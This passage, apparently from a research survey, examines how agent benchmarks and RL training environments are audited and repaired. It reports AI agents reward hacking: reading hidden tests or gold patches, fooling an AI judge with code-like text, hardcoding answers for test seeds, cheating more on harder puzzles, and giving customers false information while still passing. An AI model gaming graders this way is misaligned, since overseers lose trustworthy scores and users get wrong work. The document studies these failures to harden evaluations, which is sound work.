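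| Same, without checks on repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Isolation accounted for more than half of the reduction in successful attacks without hints, without reducing honest passes. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that patches can't make up for running the agent and the grader in the same place. The graders in the last row look safest on the attack figures alone, but they reject a fifth of the honest attempts that the others accept.

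After the loop, an attacker with three attempts per task and no hints still hacked 17.6% of the tasks. When the attacker could read the grader, most attempts succeeded, which matters for a public benchmark whose graders anyone can download. The weaker model could solve all 102 tasks, so the results may not hold for harder ones.

Some tasks cannot be fixed by changing their tests. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Inside the container, the result looks identical to an ordinary deletion.

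### Checking that an answer is really out of reach

If an agent passed by finding the answer, replaying its steps after the repair shows only that those steps no longer work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which an agent had read a protected version of the code in the project's history. The maintainers removed that history, and the replay failed as intended. But the image still contained a readable copy of a hidden test, and the agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts.

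After the maintainers deleted the copy, no new attempt found protected material. That is weak evidence that no other route exists. If each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding another route, eight attempts would all miss it about 29% of the time.

A repair also has to change what the software runs. In another task, the identifier of the gold patch appeared in a settings field that the benchmark software ignores, so deleting it would have had no effect, and the fix would have remained in the project's history.

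Blocking access to a published answer can show how hard a task is. Three models had passed a robot-modelling task by downloading a published description of the robot, each from a different place. The maintainers blocked the whole network, since blocking one address would have left the others available. Each model then made three more attempts, and only one of the nine passed. That pass was legitimate, so the task is still solvable. If all nine had failed, the maintainers would have had no evidence that the task was still solvable.

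### Versions and repeated audits

Every repair changes the benchmark slightly, so a score is hard to interpret without a version number. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases, a digital fingerprint for each task and a public record of changes. Rerunning the gold solution on a schedule can also detect changes to websites or packages that a task downloads, which a fingerprint can't. These reruns would have caught all 12 tasks that broke because of such changes in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

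A change to the agent's software can also alter scores on unchanged tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a comparison in which two agent programs used a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, than the grader did. The mismatch crashed the grader in 13 runs, which counted as failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one agent program than with another, but most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as much time. Much of the gap was therefore due to speed, and a new time limit would change the comparison.

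| What changed | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A solution by someone who has seen only the new text |
| Tests or grading code | The gold solution, an empty submission, known wrong work and saved honest solutions |
| Image or outside software | The gold solution and an empty submission, several times each |
| Agent program, time limit or network rules | That the agent program installs and runs; logs of a sample of attempts |
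| A stronger generation of models | Fresh attacks on the grader, and every task that the best models fail |

When maintainers release a new version of a benchmark, they should run several agents on both the old and new versions under the same conditions, as Buchanan and colleagues did with 19 agents. Old published scores are a poor substitute for rerunning the old version, because tasks that worked at release may have broken since.

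## What the checklists leave out

A reviewer can follow a checklist carefully and still miss a serious flaw, either because no item covers it or because the reviewer lacks the evidence to answer an item correctly. The table compares BetterBench, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, the Agent-Eval Checklist and the rubric OpenAI gave its SWE-bench annotators on their coverage of nine flaws that have affected real benchmarks. "Direct" means at least one item names the flaw. "General" means an item is broad enough to include the flaw or covers only part of it. The table excludes open questions about "other issues" because they could cover any flaw.

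| Flaw | BetterBench | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Agent-Eval Checklist | SWE-bench Verified rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified instruction | Absent | General | Absent | Direct |
| Narrow tests, which reject correct work | General | General | Absent | Direct |
| Weak tests, which accept wrong work | General | General | General | Absent |
| Answers within the agent's reach | Absent | Direct | Direct | Absent |
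| Agent and grader share an environment | Absent | General | Direct | Absent |
| Changed websites | General | Direct | Absent | Absent |
| Contamination | Direct | Direct | Absent | Absent |
| Unreliable AI judge | General | Direct | General | Absent |
| Success by improper means | Absent | General | Absent | Absent |

Some of these entries are debatable. BetterBench's entries for tests and AI judges are all based on one criterion, having a validated automatic grader, and a benchmark can partly meet that criterion without any validation. Its entry for websites is based on the requirement that the code has worked within the past year.

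The Agentic Benchmark Checklist's item on solvable tasks (T.8) may not cover unclear instructions. Zhu and colleagues failed BIRD and WebArena on this item because nobody had fully checked the tasks for ambiguity, but another reviewer could read it more narrowly. The checklist directly addresses whether graders that compare text or final states reject correct work. For unit tests, it requires only that someone has verified their correctness and quality and measured the quality objectively. It covers harmful side effects that remain in the final state, but not rules the agent breaks along the way.

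The Agent-Eval Checklist's questions on AI judges deal mainly with manipulation, but a judge can also be wrong when nobody is trying to fool it. WebArena's judge, for example, accepted an answer of 53 minutes when the correct answer was 63. The worst rating in OpenAI's rubric mentions tests that are "too broad", which could mean lenient tests, but that part of the rubric is about tests that reject correct solutions. The rubric has no question on AI judges, which is harmless because SWE-bench doesn't use them.

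### How well the scores predicted later findings

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is the only one of the four that at least partly covers all nine flaws, so its scores should have been the most likely to predict later findings. On the project website, Zhu and colleagues give SWE-bench Verified scores of 50 for outcome validity, 100 for task validity and 30.8 for reporting. But in February 2026, OpenAI reported that 82 of the benchmark's tasks were extremely difficult or impossible and that models had seen some of the solutions in training.

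SWE-bench Verified got a perfect score for task validity despite the 82 tasks. Its score of 50 for outcome validity comes from only two items. It passed the item on verified tests and failed the item on measuring test quality, for example by code coverage. The failed item is little indication of the problem OpenAI found, because low coverage suggests tests that miss errors, whereas OpenAI mainly found tests that reject correct work.

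SWE-bench Verified failed the reporting item on protection against contamination (R.3), which was a correct warning. But six of the other nine benchmarks failed it too, so readers had no reason to distrust SWE-bench Verified in particular.

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop software. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 of their runs that automatic graders had marked as failures. The table compares some of the checklist answers from 2025 with what later audits found.

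| Benchmark and item | Answer in 2025, with the reason | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: tasks are solvable (T.8) | Yes, because each comes from a real issue with a fix | OpenAI judged 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible |
| SWE-bench Verified: no vulnerabilities (T.10) | Yes, because the reviewers found none | Wang and colleagues changed nearly every result with one added file |
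| MLE-bench: answers out of reach (T.5) | Yes, because submissions are separate from the agent's environment | Wang and colleagues found answers within reach |
| WebArena: answers out of reach (T.5) | Yes, because the agent cannot access the files with the answers | Wang and colleagues found answers within reach |
| OSWorld: reference covers every correct result (O.g.1) | Yes, because the developers' paper describes verification | Dong and colleagues judged 8 of 57 failed runs correct |

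In most of these wrong answers, the reviewer accepted the developers' account or inferred that a task was sound from how the developers had built it. The checklist worked better for features a reviewer can see directly, such as OSWorld's reliance on live web pages. A "yes" is therefore stronger evidence if the reviewer records what they tried as well as which part of the paper they read.

Four of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues scored were also in the BenchJack audit. BenchJack's attacks scored above 90% on all four, although the benchmarks' overall checklist scores ranged from 45.4 for WebArena to 94.1 for MLE-bench. Only WebArena and OSWorld became much harder to attack after one round of repairs, and they had the lowest task-validity scores of the four (40 and 80, compared with 90 and 100 for the other two). Four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no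 sign among them that a high checklist score meant a more secure grader.

Zhu and colleagues describe the checklist as guidelines, not a certificate. They say their assessments apply only to the versions they examined, and later revisions could score differently. This caveat is a reasonable defence where a benchmark has changed, but it doesn't explain the result for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 task descriptions and tests were already public when they scored it.

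### Contamination

OpenAI tested for contamination by using one model to prompt others. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized about the task, and could change its approach after each reply.

After every turn, an AI judge rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so another judge checked the strong cases for this. OpenAI's researchers then read the strong examples they published.

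All three models recalled details of some tasks. Gemini received only the ID of one Django task but reproduced details of its description and fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames. Claude named the file and method that a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, had changed, and quoted a code comment verbatim.

The Claude example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Astropy fix deleted the lines Claude quoted. Those lines were in the old code, which every agent can read during the task. Remembering them could help an agent find the right place, but doesn't show that the model had memorized new code from the fix.

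Memory affected the solution more clearly in django-14725. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 and implemented it. This helped the model meet a requirement that an agent without that memory would have had to guess.

OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the examples show that contamination exists but not how much it raised any score. A failed probe doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated, because different questions might have revealed contamination. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

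A disclosure item cannot replace such a test, because it concerns what the benchmark's developers did, while contamination depends on what a model's developers trained on. The marker that BetterBench rewards works only if model developers filter out the files that contain it. GPT-5.2 could have learned about `edit_only` from Django's code or release notes, which have no such marker.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist also gives the same point for very different precautions. MLE-bench passed R.3 because its developers ran experiments to measure contamination, while BIRD and SWE-Lancer passed because they keep some tasks private. Private tasks protect only the scores on those tasks. Even a good contamination measurement applies only to the models tested, so it has to be repeated for each new model.

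### Correct results reached by improper means

A customer-service agent may produce the right booking after skipping a required check or giving the customer false information. A grader that looks only at the database will pass the run. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looks for such cases in τ-bench. The researchers ran three models four times on each task and had GPT-5 review the transcripts of the successful runs.

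A success counted as proper only if the agent followed the company's policy, described that policy accurately, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of reported successes failed at least one of these six conditions, depending on the model and the type of task.

| Model | Retail success, reported → proper | Airline success, reported → proper | Airline successes with an action against policy |
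|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% | At most about 11% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% | At most about 15% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% | At most about 29% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on reported success but lower on proper success. This difference could matter to a customer, because Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds.

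Many of the violations behind the 27% to 78% range were false statements, not forbidden actions, so the range is not the share of successes in which agents broke the rules to get the result. The last column of the table is an estimate from Cao and colleagues' breakdown of the airline cases. For GPT-5, the breakdown implies about 13 policy violations in its actions across 120 successful runs.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the AI judge had flagged and confirmed the judge's flag in about 94% to 95% of them. They didn't check the successes that the judge had cleared, so the true rate of such cases could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which could have favoured it.

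*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Across all 140 of the model's runs, though, 449 of the 723 violations were cases of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. That breaks the system's protocol but is much less serious than an unauthorised refund.

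Reviewers need to decide which rule violations should cancel a success. Cao and colleagues treated all violations equally and suggested weighting them by risk in future. None of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist's 43 items requires a review of how the agent reached its result. A useful new item would require developers to list the rules an agent must not break and check the run's log for violations of each one.

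Such checks can also reveal answers that an agent never worked out. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) traced the values in correct answers to see whether they came from code the agent had run, from its inputs or from text it had simply typed. They also reran the benchmark's grader, checked the agent's claims of success and repeated each task five times. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions.

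The other 65 passes weren't necessarily false, because a pass also failed the audit if the researchers couldn't rerun its grader or if repeated runs gave different results. On Terminal-Bench, where 42.2% of 180 passes met all four conditions, unstable results were the main reason passes failed the audit. An agent that solves a task three times out of five has some ability, even though a single pass overstates its reliability.

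### Changes after the review

A review can become outdated even if nobody edits the tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks for shortcuts. It counted a run only with evidence that a shortcut existed and that the resulting score overstated the agent's ability. A run could count even if the agent didn't intend to take a shortcut, since a faulty grader can give full marks to an empty submission.

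Researchers found misleading scores in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab and 331 of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. On Frontier Science, agents mostly found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. The rates for five other benchmarks come from runs the researchers had already selected as suspicious, so those rates don't describe the benchmarks as a whole.

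An AI judge made these decisions. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it found 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions, so the Frontier Science total may be too low.

Whether copying is a flaw depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. One AutoLab task asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. The agent submitted a published network with 60 comparisons and received full marks. A working engineer might well do the same, but the result is poor evidence that the agent can discover one itself.

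Shao and colleagues recommend repeating an audit after any change to the tasks, agents, surrounding software or graders. Giving an agent a search tool can let it find a published answer, and a more capable agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has an item on updating tasks, but none on repeating the review when new agents appear.

Websites can also change after a review. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed runs from AssistantBench, which uses the open web, and judged five of the tasks broken (21.7%). The causes included search engines that no longer worked and pages that blocked automated visitors. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

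T.6, which requires a fixed environment, offers little help with AssistantBench. The benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can find information on the current web, so using a frozen copy would change the ability being tested. Dong and colleagues instead recommend attaching dates to tasks and answers, which lets a later reviewer see when an answer may have expired.

Dong and colleagues found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts across the five benchmarks they audited were wrong. In 10.7% of the failure verdicts, the agent had done the task, and in 4.7%, the task was broken. If an agent is marked as failing 40% of a benchmark's tasks but had done the task in 10.7% of those cases, its score is about four percentage points too low. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure false passes.

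OSWorld's results are especially relevant to maintenance because the runs used OSWorld-Verified, the version its developers had spent two months repairing. Ten of the 57 failure verdicts were still wrong. One task required the laptop's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery information.

### Whether the tasks test the claimed ability

A task can have a clear instruction and a secure environment and still measure the wrong thing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent must download every page of a dataset, handle errors, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records.

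Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5, while a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The software around the models handled the errors, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing left to do.

The grader had a separate flaw. It checked the format of the submission and the agent's description of it, but not whether the records were correct. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones. An empty file with a tidy description scored 0.648.

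Fixing only the grader left the models tied, because the surrounding software still made the decisions. After a further change let the models make those decisions, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored between 0 and 0.974. Some of the lowest scores may reflect trouble copying out a long list of records, which the models now had to do themselves.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark claims to test. Otherwise, developers should either give those decisions to the model or attribute the score to the whole system. The software around a model also affects scores on benchmarks other than ComtradeBench. On τ-bench, changing that software shifted the same model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of models.

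The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has two reporting items on this subject, which require developers to state clearly how the tasks relate to the ability (R.5) and whether the benchmark evaluates a model or a whole agent system (R.6). A benchmark can pass either item even if the statement is wrong. All ten benchmarks passed both, so the items didn't distinguish between them.

The item on reporting a trivial agent's score (R.13) is more useful, but only if someone interprets the score. ComtradeBench's leaderboard already included the script that used no model, so a reviewer who checked only for a baseline would have awarded the point without noticing the problem.

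None of the four instruments has a specific item on whether simulated users behave like real people. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a comparison of simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer shifted agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

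A review of one benchmark also can't identify abilities that no benchmark tests. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A developer could report excellent results on well-built benchmarks without testing any of these abilities.

### Weights, thresholds and agreement

The checklists give reviewers little guidance on how to combine their answers. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist takes a simple average, which gave KernelBench 44.6 overall despite a zero for outcome validity. Good documentation doesn't make a benchmark's scores more accurate if its grader can't tell correct work from wrong work.

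Caban argues that evaluators should multiply losses of validity instead of averaging them. The proposed formula is

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

where V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ that of the simulated users or environment, and V₃ that of the grading. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, the result is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban presents this as a rough guide, not a proven theorem.

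The formula also assumes that the stages fail independently. If the three figures are the shares of tasks that each stage handles correctly, then under that assumption all three stages handle 42% of tasks correctly. That share rises to 70% if their failures overlap as much as possible, and falls to 25% if no two stages fail on the same task. The product is therefore not an upper limit, but it shows why an average of 75% can be much too high.

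It also isn't possible to fill in all three values for existing benchmarks. Caban tried this for five benchmark setups and couldn't quantify V₃ for any of them. Most graded by a fixed rule, and where an AI model did some of the grading, nobody had published a comparison with human graders.

The checklists also set thresholds inconsistently. Unlike BetterBench, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist has no passing score. OpenAI removes a task after one objection, which works for selecting tasks but doesn't show whether the remaining benchmark is good enough for a particular decision.

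Caban proposes minimum levels of agreement between graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system can be deployed. The two higher levels are Caban's own suggestions. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement measure that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so the share for the whole field may differ.

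Reviewers could apply the same standard to themselves. Outsiders can rarely calculate reviewers' agreement, but they can for OpenAI's annotators because OpenAI published their labels. The counts that the Zhejiang researchers reported give an alpha between about 0.36 and 0.43 for unfair tests and between about 0.10 and 0.41 for unclear issue texts, if each rating is treated as either an objection or no objection. These are ranges because the counts don't separate tasks with one objection from tasks with two.

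Both ranges are well below 0.67, even though the annotators had passed an entrance test and followed detailed written definitions. OpenAI's rule didn't depend on agreement, but one reviewer's answers to a checklist with no written scoring rules could easily be less reliable than these labels. A difference of a few points between two benchmarks' checklist scores may therefore only reflect who reviewed them.

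## Using the checklists on training environments

These checklists and review protocols were written for benchmarks. Most of their items also apply to training environments, but some matter much more there, and training has needs that none of the checklists or protocols covers.

### Why optimisation changes the standard

Suppose that in one of every 1,000 attempts, a model submits a wrong solution that the grader accepts. The chance of at least one such false pass in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance is 39% over 500 attempts, the number in one run through SWE-bench Verified, and the flaw would barely change the score. The chance rises above 99.9% over 10,000 attempts. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small coding models on 128 attempts per step, so a model makes 10,000 attempts in 79 steps. Their longest runs had more than 500 steps.

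What follows the first false pass depends on how training uses the scores. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt with the others in its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on grading errors in training, give the weight of an attempt as

weight = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

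If four of eight attempts pass, each pass has a weight of 1, but if only one passes, its weight is about 2.6. Training therefore reinforces a false pass on a task the model otherwise fails more strongly than a real pass on a task it solves half the time.

A benchmark developer can reasonably tolerate an exploit that agents almost never find, but in training the same exploit can become the model's usual way of doing the task.

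### Which items carry over

The published items fall into three groups.

| Effect of moving to training | Items | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over unchanged | Each run starts from a clean state (T.4); the agent can't reach the answers (T.5); grading happens outside the agent's container; the gold solution passes (T.7, T.9) | A failure makes the score wrong in either use |
| Matter more | Guessing rarely works (O.h.2); the agent's text can't manipulate an AI judge (O.c.2); there is no shortcut (T.10) and no way to raise the metric without doing the work (O.i.1) | Reward makes a rare success more common |
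| Lose their point | Statistical uncertainty (R.10); advice on interpreting scores (R.11); human and do-nothing baselines (R.12, R.13); BetterBench's script for replicating published results | Training rewards don't go on a leaderboard |

Liu and colleagues show why the unchanged items are still worth checking. They ran a model 60 times on SWE-bench Pro tasks with access to the project's history and the network. It passed 39 times, but in 19 of the 60 runs it had looked up the fix or the hidden tests. With both kinds of access blocked, it passed 30 times and the researchers found no cheating. They use the same restrictions for training and evaluation. They also ran the tests on the original code and the gold patch for 21,099 candidate training tasks from three public datasets. That check alone removed 3,238 tasks (15.3%), because the gold patch and the tests didn't match or the task didn't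 run.

Running a do-nothing agent is still a useful way to check that a training environment doesn't reward inaction, even though publishing its score as a baseline is no longer useful. An environment built like τ-bench's airline tasks would reward inaction on 38% of its tasks.

Removing the refusal tasks would cause a different problem, because training would then never reward a model for declining. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes a collection of tool-use environments with no such tasks, since every request calls for at least one change to the data. After supervised training on this collection, two models scored five to eight points lower on a test of whether they recognise that no available tool fits a request. It is better to keep the refusal tasks and check the agent's log for the relevant lookup.

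Tolerating badly formatted output also needs more care in training than in a benchmark. The software around an agent often corrects a malformed tool call or returns a hint, which prevents false fails. But in training, if the agent later succeeds, the reward also reinforces the malformed call. Liu and colleagues tested a public training recipe that allowed this, and performance collapsed by the 11th pass through the 160 tasks. When they withheld reward from malformed output and checked the model's raw text, the run didn't collapse.

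### An AI judge that a model learned to fool

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model exploited an AI judge during training. The benchmark's tasks run on a simulated phone with email, messaging and calendar apps. Its grader compares each state-changing action with a reference action. The grader requires an exact match for details such as an email's identifier, and an AI judge decides whether free text is equivalent to the reference text.

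When the researchers used this grader as a reward, the model learned to exploit the search tasks, where the only action to grade is a message containing the answer. It filled the message with text that looked like increasingly complex code. In one example, it wrote that it had found the user's most common contact, then put a long string of nested template commands where the name should have been, and the judge accepted the message. The researchers added the same check on the style of the agent's text to every task, and report that this stopped the hacking in later experiments.

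They also tested the grader on altered reference actions, where they knew whether each result was still correct, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 450 runs. The grader agreed with the labels on 98% of the runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. Limiting the AI judge to free text made the grader much more accurate. When an AI judge received all the actions and criteria at once, only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct.

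Neither test would reliably reveal the code-like messages, though. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that altered reference actions catch only behaviour that someone anticipated. The 450 runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, and such agents have had little opportunity to learn the grader's weaknesses. A reviewer of a training environment also needs to read high-scoring attempts from the model being trained.

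### A checklist for building environments

Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, wrote a checklist for the construction stage. Their system turns ordinary software, such as accounting or medical-imaging programs, into environments for agents. One AI agent installs the software, loads realistic data and collects evidence such as screenshots and logs. Another agent audits the evidence against 11 items:

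- The application is running and in the correct starting state.
- A window is visible on the screen.
- The data files exist and aren't empty.
- The records that the task depends on are present.
- No result files remain from earlier runs.
- The setup has recorded the start time.
- The agent can write to the output folders.
- It can also write to the project files.
- The core tools run.
- The network works if the task needs it.
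- The script that exports the result produces valid output.

These items are more concrete than the environment items in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and a reviewer can check most of them with a command or a screenshot. However, they hardly cover the grader. The item on the export script concerns the format of the result, not whether the grader would judge the result correctly.

The auditing agent also has broader instructions on clear task descriptions and authentic data. It must ignore comments in the code and distrust the building agent's account of its own work. In an environment for Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, the auditing agent found that one task, to report a number of queries, gives the correct answer, "19", as an example of the answer format. Another task is to identify the address that sent the most data, but the file contains only two addresses, so a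 guess would earn the reward half the time.

The auditor still passed the Wireshark environment "with moderate issues". It also passed an environment for the business program Odoo despite two problems it had labelled critical, both involving screenshots that didn't show what the building agent claimed. The system returns such findings to the building agent for correction, but a developer should read the individual findings before relying on a pass.

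A model scores each run by completing a task checklist from screenshots. The run scores zero if a separate integrity checklist shows that the agent bypassed the intended software or fabricated a result. Aggarwal and colleagues reviewed the integrity flags on about 3,000 runs. Of 21 flagged runs with high scores, 15 involved a real violation, but all 15 had already failed the task checklist. Three of the six false alarms had perfect task scores, so the integrity check would have penalised honest work.

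The integrity check might be more useful during reinforcement learning, where a model has many chances to find shortcuts. Aggarwal and colleagues instead trained a small model to imitate about 2,000 successful runs, which gives the model less opportunity to exploit flaws in a grader.

### What training needs that benchmark checklists lack

A benchmark can include tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from such tasks, because all the rewards in the group are equal and every attempt therefore has a weight of zero. For this reason, *LegoEnv* uses tasks that a teacher model solved in one to six of eight attempts. It also includes 220 tasks that the teacher never solved, to encourage exploration.

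If no honest attempt at those unsolved tasks succeeds, a false pass is the only way to earn reward. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models puzzles at five levels of difficulty and planted two ways to cheat (a hidden solution file and a bug in the puzzle's code). Most of the models cheated more often as the puzzles became harder. The researchers didn't train the models on these puzzles, but rewarding the cheating would probably strengthen the tendency. When a model first passes a task it has always failed, someone should read that attempt before training reinforces it further.

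Removing tasks that the model always solves can also hide a decline. Liu and colleagues retired a task once all eight attempts had passed. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 95% on a sample of retired tasks at step 350, but only 85% on the same tasks at step 500. The training reward barely fell because its calculation counted every retired task as solved. A 9-billion-parameter model showed almost no forgetting. Developers should retest a sample of retired tasks during a run.

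A training collection also needs variety. Aggarwal and colleagues found that training their small model on more kinds of software improved its performance, including on software it had never used. In *LegoEnv*, the training reward kept rising after the pass rate on separate tasks had levelled off, which suggests that the model was adapting to the training environments. A reviewer can detect this only by tracking scores on tasks outside the training set.

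Those outside tasks must also be different enough from the training tasks. Benchmark checklists recommend steps that benchmark developers can take against contamination, such as keeping tasks private, but the developer of a training set has to search it for benchmark tasks. Liu and colleagues screened their training tasks against SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and colleagues had a model rate the similarity of every pair of tasks for the same software. They linked pairs that were at least "very similar" and assigned each linked group as a whole to either training or testing, which prevents near-copies from being split between the two.

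Finally, reviewers have to recheck the graders as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They recommend measuring false passes and false fails on the model's own work at the start and end of training.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, go further by repairing environments during training. When an attempt exploits a flaw, they patch the environment for later attempts but leave the attempt's reward unchanged, because a penalty could give the model a reason to hide its exploits. Across 20 controlled experiments, repair during training cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of held-out tasks the model solved within eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Repair during training worked better than hardening the graders beforehand,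 which missed some flaws that appeared only as the model improved.

### The cost of reviewing thousands of tasks

The revision that produced SWE-bench Pro V2 took 404 engineer-hours for 731 tasks. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take about 5,500 hours, or around three years of full-time work for one engineer, even with AI audits screening the tasks first. Training collections do reach this size. Aggarwal and colleagues built 12,103 tasks. Liu and colleagues started with 21,099 candidates, which would take nearly 11,700 hours.

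Developers therefore leave most of the review to AI models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for coding tasks that assesses whether the instruction is clear and the tests are adequate, separately from whether the task runs. Liu and colleagues gave an AI agent the gold patch, the tests and a command line. The agent wrote wrong patches from the issue text and ran them against the tests, so it judged the tests by running them as well as reading them. Of the 17,861 tasks that had passed the basic check, 5,351 (30%) gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. The agent kept 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose issues it had rewritten to state what the tests require.

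To test this filter, Liu and colleagues trained one model on the 7,500 tasks and another on 7,500 rejected tasks from the same sources. The model trained on the filtered tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the two. It had also mastered 35.3% of its training tasks by step 250, compared with 23.8% for the other model. A filter like this can therefore save computing time as well as engineers' time.

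### Wrong work in public training data

A weak test matters most when a model has received credit for wrong work. Rajan looked for such cases in three public collections of successful agent runs. The largest audit covers SWE-smith, whose tasks have artificially inserted bugs. Its developers trained a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on 5,016 runs that they kept because the patches passed the tests. The tests therefore served as the reward, even though the model learned by imitating the runs.

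Rajan selected one patch that wasn't a copy of the gold fix for each task in 12 projects, then ran each patch and its gold fix on the same inputs. If the results differed on a case that the issue describes, an AI reviewer judged whether the patch was wrong. Rajan checked R2E-Gym the same way. For Open-SWE-Traces, a collection from NVIDIA, Rajan sampled runs across 229 projects and required several AI verdicts before counting a patch as wrong.

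| Collection | Rewarded runs checked | Different on a case the issue describes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | Not reported | 9 (2.3%) |

AI models made all of these judgements, without any human labels. On SWE-smith, a second model agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong but also rejected 32 that the first had accepted or left undecided. The rate is between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on how one combines the two reviews.

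The collections are hard to rank from these rates because the procedures differed. The audits of SWE-smith and R2E-Gym left out copies of the gold fix, which made up 7% and 14% of the patches that Rajan could extract, so their rates among all rewarded runs are probably slightly lower. The Open-SWE-Traces audit had a stricter rule for calling a patch wrong, which would lower its rate. Counting every patch that only one of its AI reviewers called wrong would raise the rate to 4.4%.

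Some of the wrong patches look like deliberate attempts to game the tests. One in SWE-smith checks for the random seeds the tests use and returns prepared answers from a table. Others look like ordinary mistakes, such as a login component that no longer checks for a secure connection. In two of the nine cases from Open-SWE-Traces, the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a patch could leave the issue unfixed and still earn the reward.

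The gold fix can also be at fault. In 15 of the SWE-smith differences that the reviewer judged harmless, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold fix did.

### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Random grading errors affect training differently from errors that a model can learn to trigger, and evidence on the harm from grading errors looks contradictory when the two are combined. A random false pass is equally likely for any wrong attempt. If all the errors are random, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong attempts is 1 − a − b, where a is the false-pass rate and b is the false-fail rate. With a at 20% and b at 10%, the training signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect grader, so the model should learn more slowly but in the right direction. If a and b add up to 100%, the reward contains no information about which attempts are correct.

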